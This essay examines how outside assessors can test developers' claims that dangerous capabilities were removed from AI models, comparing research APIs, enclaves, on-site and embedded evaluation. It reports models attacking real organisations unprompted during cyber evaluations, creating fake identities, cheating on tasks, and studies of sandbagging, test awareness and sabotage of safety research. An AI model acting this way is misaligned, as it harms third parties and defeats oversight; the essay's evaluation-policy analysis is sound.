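Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusal training to help with a cyberattack. Vetting evaluators and recording what they do would reduce this risk, but misuse could be hard to spot in the records because evaluators have to ask dangerous questions as part of the job. In 2026, models running without safeguards caused more trouble than malicious evaluators did, by attacking real organisations without being asked to.

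Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic had started reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed similar break-ins by its own models.

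Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because an outside party's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic revealed a fourth incident in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts to find the four evaluations, all built by the same partner.

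UK AISI had a separate incident in July while testing Claude Mythos 5. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it took actions they had not authorised. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub. Anthropic later described the model's behaviour as severe. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations, so a failure in one assessor's test can also delay the work of others.

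The incidents show that a test environment can fail even when everyone involved means well. Anthropic blamed its operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. RUSI's matrix would not have helped a developer anticipate the models' behaviour, because Hurel and colleagues mention models that misbehave on their own but deliberately concentrate on risks that arise from human actions.

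The incidents are much weaker evidence against letting assessors inspect weights or activations. The danger came from capable models that had tools and internet access. A model needs neither when an assessor trains a probe on 1,000 stored statements, scores known answers, or fine-tunes the model and gives it a biology exam.

The security objection is strongest when the developer claims to have removed hacking skill, because the assessor then has to let the model run programs and attack practice targets. The version from before the removal is the most dangerous to test this way, so the assessor could ask the developer to run it on the developer's own isolated machines and return the results. The assessor and developer should also check that the test network has no route to the internet before switching off the safeguards, since Anthropic's partner apparently believed its environment was isolated.

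### Findings that would help an attacker

A successful assessment may produce a prompt that unlocks a dangerous capability, or a small set of training examples that restores it, and criminals would want either. Charnock and colleagues warn that fine-tuning data, ways around safeguards and weaknesses in filters could help attackers if they leaked. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results. A developer could argue that the public would have been safer if nobody had run the test.

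The weakness exists whether or not an assessor finds it, and someone else may find it. Carlini and colleagues exploited a flaw that a second group discovered at about the same time. They told every affected service they knew of, waited until defences were in place before publishing, and deleted the data from the attack. An assessor can do the same with a failed removal. The public report can give the number of training steps and the share of the capability that came back, while only the developer receives the prompts and training data.

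This works less well for a model whose weights are already public, because the developer can't repair downloaded copies. Even a bare statement that 64 examples restored the capability would show an attacker that the attempt is worth making, so an assessor may need to withhold more of the result.

### Trade secrets and rival clients

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, set out its members' position that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need and that developers should protect their training data and weights. It also expects assessors to show they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. In its view, outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests exactly, because doing so would reveal valuable company secrets.

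Training secrets can be very valuable because a competitor that learned which data, filters and methods worked could avoid many expensive experiments. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety.

An assessor of a removal claim can do without much of this information. The assessor needs to know how the developer removed the capability, but usually not how it made the model good at programming or cheap to run. However, a good removal method may itself be a trade secret. In that case, the assessor could still learn something useful from the yes-or-no answers suggested in the sample request, without the developer revealing the whole method.

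Developers also worry about assessors who work for their rivals. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who reviews several companies could accidentally pass on what they learned. A contract can forbid an assessor to share documents, but it cannot make them forget that a particular method worked. The developer could insist on separate teams for rival clients, or a waiting period before an assessor moves from one client to another.

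Banning assessors from working for rivals altogether would probably do more harm than good. The Forum says that few organisations can do this work well, and a ban would leave developers with even fewer to choose from. Each assessor would also depend on one client for its income, which would make it harder for the assessor to publish bad news about that client.

### Staff time, launch dates and blame

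The safeguards for deep access also take work. Someone has to set up the accounts, build the test environment, watch for misuse and answer the assessor's questions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have no staff with experience of this, or may need its experienced staff for other work. The Forum says that repeating a full set of evaluations takes substantial time and computing power. Standard agreements and a single contact person at the developer would save some effort, but the first assessment of a new kind will still take a lot of work.

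Charnock and colleagues also accept that a longer assessment may delay a release. Four weeks matters to a company whose rivals release new models several times a year. Starting on an earlier snapshot, as in the sample request, would shorten the wait. The developer could also launch on time by claiming only that the model refuses certain requests, and wait until the assessor has finished before announcing that the capability is gone. That option doesn't suit an open release, because nobody can undo one.

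Liability is harder to settle. If a model without safeguards breaks into a company's systems during a test, that company may want compensation from both the developer and the assessor. Hurel and colleagues suggest liability waivers and protection for good-faith research. These can divide responsibility between the developer and the assessor, but the company that was attacked is not a party to their contract. Insurance and a properly isolated test environment would help that company more than any waiver.

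A developer may also fear bad publicity, particularly if the assessor makes a mistake. An assessor might teach a model some biology, mistake this for recovered knowledge and announce that the removal failed. The Forum says that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality, so this concern is reasonable. It justifies letting the developer check the draft and publish a reply, but not letting it suppress accurate findings, especially if it has used the removal to reassure the public.

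The Forum's own report also contains a good argument for outside tests. According to the report, adversarial testing has shown that behavioural training often changes a model only superficially and leaves harmful capabilities accessible. The report also lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common reasoning errors that outside reviewers can catch. A developer that accepts both points can hardly treat its own failure to find a capability as proof of removal.

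### Is security a pretext?

A critic could claim that developers use security as a pretext for avoiding embarrassment or scrutiny. Kembery and colleagues don't go that far, but they argue that companies may lack the incentive to manage access responsibly, especially when doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders. They also argue that overly strict policies could concentrate power and hold back important research.

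Some evidence fits the charge. Hurel and colleagues cite research which found that access policies differ widely between major AI companies, with some giving outsiders almost no access to unreleased models, even though they face many of the same thieves. Developers have also refused requests that carry little security risk. Outside evaluators have often had only a week of access, although giving an assessor who already has text access another two weeks exposes few new secrets. Anthropic gave partners such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco access to Mythos Preview, and its contractors could also access Anthropic models. A developer that gives dozens of outside workers access to a model needs a specific reason to refuse an assessor the same access.

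Other evidence suggests that developers' security concerns are at least partly sincere. The Mythos breach and the LLaMA leak were real. After the attack by Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI and Google restricted features for their paying customers, which they would have had little reason to do if security were only an excuse for avoiding assessors. OpenAI had also given the researchers permission to attack its models. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. The RUSI project's paper argues for secure access and against blanket restrictions, although Google's support for the project could be seen as an attempt to shape the rules.

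Differences between companies may also have innocent causes. A developer with weak internal security takes a greater risk by admitting visitors than one with strong security. Hurel and colleagues also cite a UK government paper that found evaluators struggle to get information partly because AI developers have no established way of providing it. A company may refuse a request only because nobody there knows who could approve it.

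An assessor usually can't tell why a developer refused access, but can test whether the stated reason fits. The assessor can ask what risk the access would create, whether customers or contractors already have it, and what safer version the developer would accept. Suppose a developer refuses to release activations because they might reveal the weights. Its explanation is believable if it offers to train the assessor's probes on its own machines and return only the predictions. If it also refuses to do that and won't say what else could leak, its explanation is much harder to believe, and the assessor should publish both refusals with the findings.

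## Ways to give deep access without handing over the model

Most of the developer's objections are to others getting a copy of the weights, a secret method or a version of the model without safeguards. An assessor can avoid many of these objections by leaving the model where it is and sending the test to it. The arrangements for doing this differ in which checks they allow, what they cost, and how much the assessor must accept without verifying.

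### Research APIs

A research API accepts more kinds of request than an ordinary text-in, text-out API, while the weights stay on the developer's server. For example, an assessor could upload 1,000 labelled statements, have the server train a probe on 800 of them, and get back only its predictions for the other 200. Returning one layer's activations for all 1,000 statements, at 4,096 numbers each, would release about 4.1 million numbers and give a thief much more information about the model.

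Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023 that developers build research APIs for trusted researchers. Their core list covers logits and control over sampling, fine-tuning, stable model versions, better information about each model, and access to families of related models. An API with all of these features could support most of the checks on outputs and the retraining checks. The related models could include the version from before the removal. Probes and steering would also need access to activations, which the core list leaves out. However, the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed expected tools for studying a model's internals to become important for evaluations.

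The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic service run from Northeastern University in the United States, already lets researchers work on a model's activations remotely. They write a program that names the layers they want to read or change, and the service runs it inside a large model on its own machines. This shows that the engineering works, but the service hosts models whose weights are already public, so it has never had to stop users from reconstructing secret weights.

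A research API is expensive to build but fairly cheap to reuse, so it suits a developer who expects many assessments. The assessor has to trust that the server runs the named version of the model and carries out requests correctly.

### Tests that the developer runs

The assessor can also write the whole test and let the developer run it. The assessor supplies the questions, training data, settings and marking program, and the developer returns the raw answers and logs. This allows any check, including those that need the weights, while any dangerous version of the model stays on the developer's isolated machines. The developer needs to provide staff time but doesn't need a new service.

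Apollo Research has proposed starting with tests of this kind for models that are still in training. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the proposal, in which the developer could run a fixed set of tests itself or score prompts that the evaluator sends. METR had a more limited role when OpenAI tried to make its gpt-oss model dangerous before releasing it. According to METR's list of publications, *Updates*, it reviewed the methods and made recommendations, which OpenAI followed up on.

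Fixed tests make it hard to follow up on an unexpected result. If each round takes two working days, an assessor with 20 days gets at most ten rounds, and a search over learning rates could use up several of them.

The assessor also has to trust the developer almost completely, though spot checks help. Suppose the developer reports 120 fine-tuning runs, and the assessor picks ten at random and watches the developer repeat them from the start. If 24 of the reported runs were falsified, the assessor would have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. But a developer who wanted to hide a failed removal might need to falsify only the one run that restored the capability, and the assessor would have only about an 8 per cent chance of picking it. The assessor should therefore choose some of the repeats by judgement, starting with the settings that usually work best.

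### Work on the developer's premises

Assessors can visit the developer and run the tests themselves on its machines. The developer screens them, gives them temporary accounts and lets them see only what their task needs. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including document rooms, escorts and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' own devices. On site, assessors could run every check, including retraining with a custom loss function, and change the plan whenever a result looked odd.

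Outsiders have done this kind of work at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to METR's list, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both projects found new weaknesses. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood researchers also spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT Research reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training. None of these projects tested a claim that a capability had been removed. An assessor of such a claim could face a similar restriction, though, and be allowed to test the model but not to ask how the developer changed it.

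Working on site also reduces what a thief could steal from the assessor. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If it had held a copy of an unreleased model, its own defences would have mattered far more.

The main burdens are travel, background checks and the time employees spend supervising assessors. The assessors still have to trust that the machines they are given hold the right model.

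### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It could let an assessor test a secret model with secret questions. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The manufacturer also builds a secret signing key into each chip, which the chip uses to prove what software it is running.

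Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an evaluator and a developer can share an enclave:

1. One of them rents the machine and starts the enclave, which gives that party the power to switch it off but no other advantage.
2. Each asks the chip for a signed report containing a hash of the software, and compares it with the hash of the software they agreed to use.
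3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the encrypted questions and the marking code.
4. Each reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, as long as a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

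In August 2026, Google and several partners announced the first use of this method on a company's secret model. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions on subjects that included biological weapons and cyberattacks. No model had ever processed these questions, which came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software for both projects, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Anthropic and UK AISI used only public material in a 2024 trial. The model in that trial was GPT-2, which was already five years old, and MINT Research reports that the test had five rows of data.

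*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement of the pilot, says that Google cannot see the evaluators' prompts. The technical report shows that this still depends partly on trusting Google. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In the pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and its services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of Google's code for running the model was too hard to rewrite with approved functions, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code.

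Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, a figure from NVIDIA, which makes the processor they used. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort. The model also fitted on a single processor, whereas the largest frontier models would need many enclaves working together, which the team plans to try next. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties have to be online at the same time.

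The pilots ran prompts, but the same design could allow probes or fine-tuning if both sides approved the code. The developer could not see the fine-tuning data, so it would probably insist that the enclave delete the retrained model and release only test scores.

### Cryptographic proofs

A developer may also be able to prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. It first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights that the developer can't later match to different weights. It then runs the model on the assessor's question and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a file that the assessor's computer can check against the question, the answer and the commitment.

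Checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it. Suppose a developer says that multiplying two tables, A and B, gives a third, C, and each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. The assessor can instead pick a random list of 4,096 numbers, r, and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 50 million. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. A zero-knowledge proof combines shortcuts like this with cryptography, so the assessor can check the result without seeing the tables.

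With a zero-knowledge proof, the assessor would no longer have to trust a chip manufacturer or cloud provider, but producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. Charnock and colleagues think that privacy tools such as zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves probably need to handle large calculations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. Fine-tuning would add even more computing, because the proof would have to cover the gradients and weight changes at every step. Zero-knowledge proofs also don't hide the assessor's questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them. For now, an assessor could perhaps use these proofs to verify a few answers from a small model, but not to run a removal assessment on a frontier model.

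### Government institutes

A government institute can sign a standing agreement with a developer, test models before release and handle classified information that a private assessor may not be allowed to see, such as details of biological threats. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the British and American institutes as voluntary, whereas the European Commission has the power to demand access.

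The institute can run whichever checks the agreement allows, and it pays its own staff. A private assessor could also ask the institute to run a test that the developer won't let outsiders run. However, the public may get only a short summary, as with UK AISI's assessment of Opus 4.7. Governments also have their own priorities. In 2025, the US government refocused its institute on national security, with a mandate that includes looking for weaknesses and hidden behaviour in rival countries' AI systems.

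### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with some of the access employees have. They can read internal documents and question the people who removed the capability, which they couldn't do through an API or enclave. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

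The two companies soon disagreed with evaluators over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

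Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

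Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' design because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share details the risk assessment needs. An assessor who wanted to probe particular layers would probably have to request an exception. METR also keeps the evaluation team's work from its other researchers, including those working with Anthropic on separate projects.

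METR's earlier work gives some reason to expect it to be candid. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research and published its finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It probably has the most relevant expertise for checking a claim that Anthropic had removed dangerous biological capabilities from a model, but it has less freedom than METR to report that the removal failed. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

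Anthropic has also hired Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and pays for this work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

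OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, another evaluator, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help monitor training.

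These projects are narrower than what Altman promised. Zvi points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work, and can speak only to certain people. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined. None of the projects is designed to test whether a capability has been removed.

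Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an engineer who knows that a removal method failed in an internal test might now hesitate to tell an assessor.

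### Is the tested model the one customers get?

Whenever the developer controls the machines, it could supply the wrong model, by mistake or on purpose. To help guard against this, the developer can compute a hash of the weights before testing begins, sign it, and state that customers will get a model with the same hash. If somebody later shows that the released weights have a different hash, the developer has broken that promise.

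The fingerprint is only as reliable as the computer that produces it. An assessor on the premises can watch the developer hash the file and load it, and in an enclave, approved software can do both. Over an ordinary API, the assessor receives the fingerprint but can't tell which file it came from.

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. This changes the hash, even if the answers stay almost the same. The developer should therefore round the model before the test, particularly because rounding might affect how well an unlearned capability stays hidden. The hash covers only the file, so the signed statement should list the system prompt, filters and tools separately.

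The fingerprint also doesn't show what runs on the servers that customers use. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose using secure hardware to let users verify that the model they are using passed an audit, and they have built a prototype. To give users of a large commercial service the same assurance, the developer would have to run all its servers on such hardware and replace the signed record after every update.

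Until then, the assessor can compare behaviour after release by putting several hundred harmless questions to both the public service and the tested model, as in the fingerprinting method that Fang and colleagues used on resellers. Some of the questions should come from harmless subjects close to the removed one, because extra unlearning or a missing removal step is most likely to change those answers. Ordinary randomness or a changed system prompt could still cause a false alarm.

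### Can the developer adapt to the tests?

A developer who sees the questions could train the model to fail them or add a filter that blocks them. This can also happen unintentionally, since logged questions can end up in the training data for a later version. The developer could also recognise the assessor's account and give it a different model.

The assessor can check for this by holding some questions back. Suppose they split 400 questions at random into two sets of 200, use the first set in early tests and save the second for the final version. If the final version gets 30 per cent of the first set right and 45 per cent of the second, the 15-point gap is about three times what chance would typically produce, and the removal has probably worked better on the questions the developer had seen. The assessor can give the developer a hash of the whole list in advance and reveal the list later,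 to show that they didn't choose the second set to embarrass the developer.

Each question stays secret only until its first use on a machine that the developer can monitor. An enclave protects the questions for longer. An assessor working through an API has to write more questions, and good questions on dangerous biology are expensive. Even with new questions, the assessor can't tell whether the developer has suppressed the whole subject, so the assessor still needs the retraining checks.

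Fine-tuning reveals more about the assessor's plan, because the developer can read the training file. The assessor can mix in jobs on harmless subjects so the developer can't easily tell which result matters. They can also repeat a few tests from an ordinary customer account that the developer doesn't know is theirs, if the contract allows it and the questions are safe to send.

### Choosing an arrangement

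The table compares what each arrangement could allow. "Weights" means reading or altering them directly.

| Arrangement | Text and token probabilities | Fine-tuning | Activations | Weights | What the assessor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Yes | Yes, if the developer includes it | Only through approved operations | No | The server runs the named version and the requested operations |
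| Tests run by the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly everything, apart from spot checks |
| Work on the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under supervision | The machines hold the right model |
| Secure enclave | Yes; the pilots ran prompts | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Only through approved code | The chip manufacturer, the cloud provider and any code nobody could inspect |
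| Cryptographic proof | Small models only | Too costly for now | Too costly for now | No | The weights behind the proof are the ones customers get |
| Government institute | Yes | If the agreement allows it | If the agreement allows it | If the agreement allows it | For the public, the institute's summary |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | If the terms allow it | If the terms allow it | If the terms allow it | Staff speak freely and redactions stay narrow |

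Suppose an assessor has four weeks to find out whether fine-tuning restores the virus knowledge that a developer says it removed from a closed frontier model. The assessor can't rely on an enclave, because nobody has publicly shown one working with a model that large, and the code review could take all four weeks. Cryptographic proofs would take too much computation. Negotiating an embedded role could also take longer than the test. A government institute could do the work if it already had fine-tuning access, but the assessor can't arrange that in a month.

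The best choice is a private fine-tuning endpoint on the developer's machines, combined with two short visits. The assessor can then query each retrained model directly, which makes false results harder to produce than if the developer ran the tests and sent back the answers. Before the four weeks begin, the developer should have the endpoint working with screening turned off, and the tested model, its earlier version and the comparison model should all be available through it.

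During the first three days, two of the assessor's staff visit to watch the developer hash and load the three models. They also check that the fine-tuning procedure can recover a harmless skill the developer has hidden in a copy of the model. The team then works remotely for seven days on the 120 runs in the sample request. It should start with very small training sets, since *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of its sandbagging models.

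The assessor spends the third week repeating the most successful runs with slightly different learning rates. In the last week, the two staff return and hash the final version. They then watch the successful attack that used the least compute run on it from the start, or the most promising attack if none succeeded. They test the attacked model on questions that the developer hasn't seen.

If the endpoint still doesn't work by the third day, the assessor should have the developer run the jobs instead. That leaves 17 days, enough for about eight two-day rounds, and the visiting staff can stay to watch the most important runs.

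## What an assessor can claim at each level of access

Most readers of an assessment will rely on the assessor's short summary without seeing the data. The table lists four findings an assessor might report about a model whose developer says it no longer knows how to make viruses more dangerous. The figures are invented. The first finding contradicts the developer's claim. Each later finding supports the claim better than the one above it, but takes more access or more work.

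| Finding | Least access | Evidence required | Sentence for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor found the capability | Text in and out | Correct, specific answers from a named version, with no web search and no answers in the prompt | "Version 3.2 answered 41 of our 100 questions correctly and in usable detail, so it has the capability." |
| The assessor did not find it with these methods and this budget | Text in and out, ideally also for the version from before the removal | The prompts, languages, tools and number of attempts, and a check that the same methods work on the earlier version | "In 3,000 attempts in four languages, a version without filters or refusal training gave no useful answer. We did not retrain it, so its weights may still hold the knowledge." |
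| Short retraining did not restore it | A fine-tuning endpoint that accepts the assessor's data | Runs at several learning rates, a retrained model that still handles ordinary tasks, and a successful trial of the procedure on a hidden harmless skill | "In 60 runs of up to 256 steps, fine-tuning never raised the score by more than 3 points. Longer training or other data might." |
| Restoring it cost about as much as teaching it to a never-taught model | The same endpoint with a large budget, and the comparison model behind it; full weights if outsiders will have them | The cheapest route to the same score for each model, and a margin, set in advance, for "about as much" | "By our cheapest method, the model needed 9,000 steps to reach 60 per cent. A similar model that never saw the material needed 10,000." |

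An assessor can test whether the prompts can elicit the capability by trying them on the model as it was before unlearning. If they fail there too, their failure on the unlearned model is very little evidence that the capability has been removed. If 3,000 independent attempts on the unlearned model all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.1 per cent, but only for prompts like the ones the assessor tried.

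The last finding needs a margin because training runs vary. Suppose repeated runs take between 6,000 and 12,000 steps to restore the capability in the unlearned model, and between 8,000 and 12,000 to teach it to the never-taught one. Restoring the capability might then take anywhere from half as many steps as teaching it to one and a half times as many. The assessor has failed to detect a difference but has not shown that the two are similar. One solution is to decide beforehand that the unlearned model must need at least, say, 80 per cent as many steps as the never-taught one, and to repeat the runs until the range is narrow enough to tell whether it does.

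A probe result showing traces of the knowledge doesn't fit into this order, because the model may be unable to use that knowledge. The assessor can report the result separately, as a reason to try harder to restore the capability.

### Why "removed" needs a budget and a comparison

No level of access supports the unqualified claim that a capability has been removed. Even an assessor who has the full weights for a year can try only some methods, and someone else may have a better method or more money. The claim therefore needs to include the methods, time and money spent trying to recover the capability. It also needs to include a comparison with the training required to teach the same capability to a model that never learned it, because enough training can teach a subject such as biology to almost any large model.

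Testing laboratories face a similar problem with safes and rate them in minutes. A TL-30 rating means that a safe's door withstood 30 minutes of attack with specified tools, which is more informative than "burglar-proof." A press release about a model could be nearly as brief: "It resisted retraining for about as long as a model that never learned the subject, in tests of up to 10,000 steps."

### Three accurate reports on one model

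Che and colleagues' results for representation rerouting show how much three accurate reports on the same model can differ. The original Llama model scored 70 per cent on the biology exam, where guessing gives 25, and unlearning lowered its score to 26. Suppose three assessors now test the unlearned model, each with a different level of access.

An assessor with text access could run only two of the study's five input attacks: prompts written by people, and a method in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. The other three need token probabilities or gradients. The best of all five reached 28 per cent, so the text-only report might read:

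> Our text prompts raised the model's score from 26 per cent to no more than 28. We did not retrain the model or examine its internals, so we do not know whether its weights still hold the knowledge.

An assessor with a fine-tuning endpoint would see something very different. Fine-tuning added more than 30 points for every method that, like this one, had largely preserved the model's general abilities. That puts the score above 56 per cent and the recovered share above 68 per cent:

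Fine-tuning on no more than 128 examples raised the score from 26 per cent to more than 56 per cent. Anyone who can fine-tune this model can therefore obtain most of the capability with little data.

The second sentence is true whether the training restored old knowledge or taught new facts. To claim that the knowledge had remained in the model, the assessor would also have to fine-tune on unrelated text or test a model that was never taught it, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

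An assessor with the full weights could try every attack in the study:

> Our best attack raised the score to 66 per cent and recovered 91 per cent of what the model had lost. The same set of attacks raised the original model's score from 70 to 75 per cent.

If this assessor used the original model's attacked score as the ceiling, the recovered share would be about 82 per cent, still most of what the model had lost. The assessor would reach nearly the same verdict with fine-tuning access as with full weights. The weights would have mattered more if fine-tuning had failed, because the assessor could then have used them to try other methods.

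The text-only report is accurate, but people could easily cite it as proof of removal. The developer might quote only the first sentence. A journalist might then write that independent testers could not find the knowledge, and readers would conclude that it was gone. If the report also gave the share recovered by text attacks (5 per cent), some readers would infer that the other 95 per cent no longer existed. The assessor can make these misreadings less likely by stating the result and its limit in one sentence: "Text prompts did not recover the knowledge, and the developer did not let us try retraining." That sentence should also appear in the summary, since many people will read nothing else.

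### How evaluators word their limits

The published evaluations below do not test claims of removal, but their authors had to decide what to conclude from restricted access.

For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, METR relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that "relevant capabilities were not artificially suppressed in the model", that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR said it had not verified these assurances and was assuming they were true.

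METR estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. It concluded that further development along the same trend would pose a low risk, over the following six months, of speeding up AI research more than tenfold or of producing models that acquire the resources to run independently of people. It also checked whether it might have underestimated the model. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to about 3 hours and 30 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours and 50 minutes. METR thought the model was unlikely to have underperformed deliberately, but called its evidence on that point weak.

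METR's access supports a lower bound on what the model could do. The reassuring conclusion also depends on OpenAI's assurances, as METR made clear. An assessor of a removal claim couldn't use the same approach, because a developer that has applied unlearning can't truthfully promise that it suppressed nothing. If the developer promises instead that the capability is gone, it is only repeating the claim the assessor is supposed to test.

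METR (2026) had more trouble with a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its access, all through an API, included the final version, a "railfree" version and raw chains of thought. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an error range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

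METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, but a reader should treat the conclusion as resting partly on OpenAI's evidence. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. An assessor who signs similar terms should also publish them, so that readers can allow for the possibility that a worse finding would have been blocked.

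Access can also differ between models in the same study. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. It reports that the researchers could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. Good behaviour from GPT-5 would be weaker evidence than the same behaviour from the Anthropic models, because the researchers could not check whether GPT-5's reasoning had included sabotage as an option and rejected it. An assessor comparing capability removal in two models has the same problem if they have more access to one than to the other.

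UK AISI worded a later negative result particularly well, because it explained what the result didn't establish and why. It reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It warned that this was "not sufficient to conclude" that models would never do so in real use, because it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and the models might have behaved differently if they realised they were being tested.

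*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 per cent of samples and, in 48 per cent, reasoned about how its work would be graded. Apollo Research concluded that it couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in these tests than it would elsewhere.

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it understood that high scores might lead to unlearning or prevent its release. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the model still answered every question correctly in two versions of the test and scored 99.6 per cent on a third task. But the evaluators found at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52 per cent of these samples, compared with none in the control samples. The results support the claim that GPT-5.5 did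 not sandbag in these tests, but not that it never would, because a model that recognises a test may answer honestly for that reason.

### Standards for stating confidence

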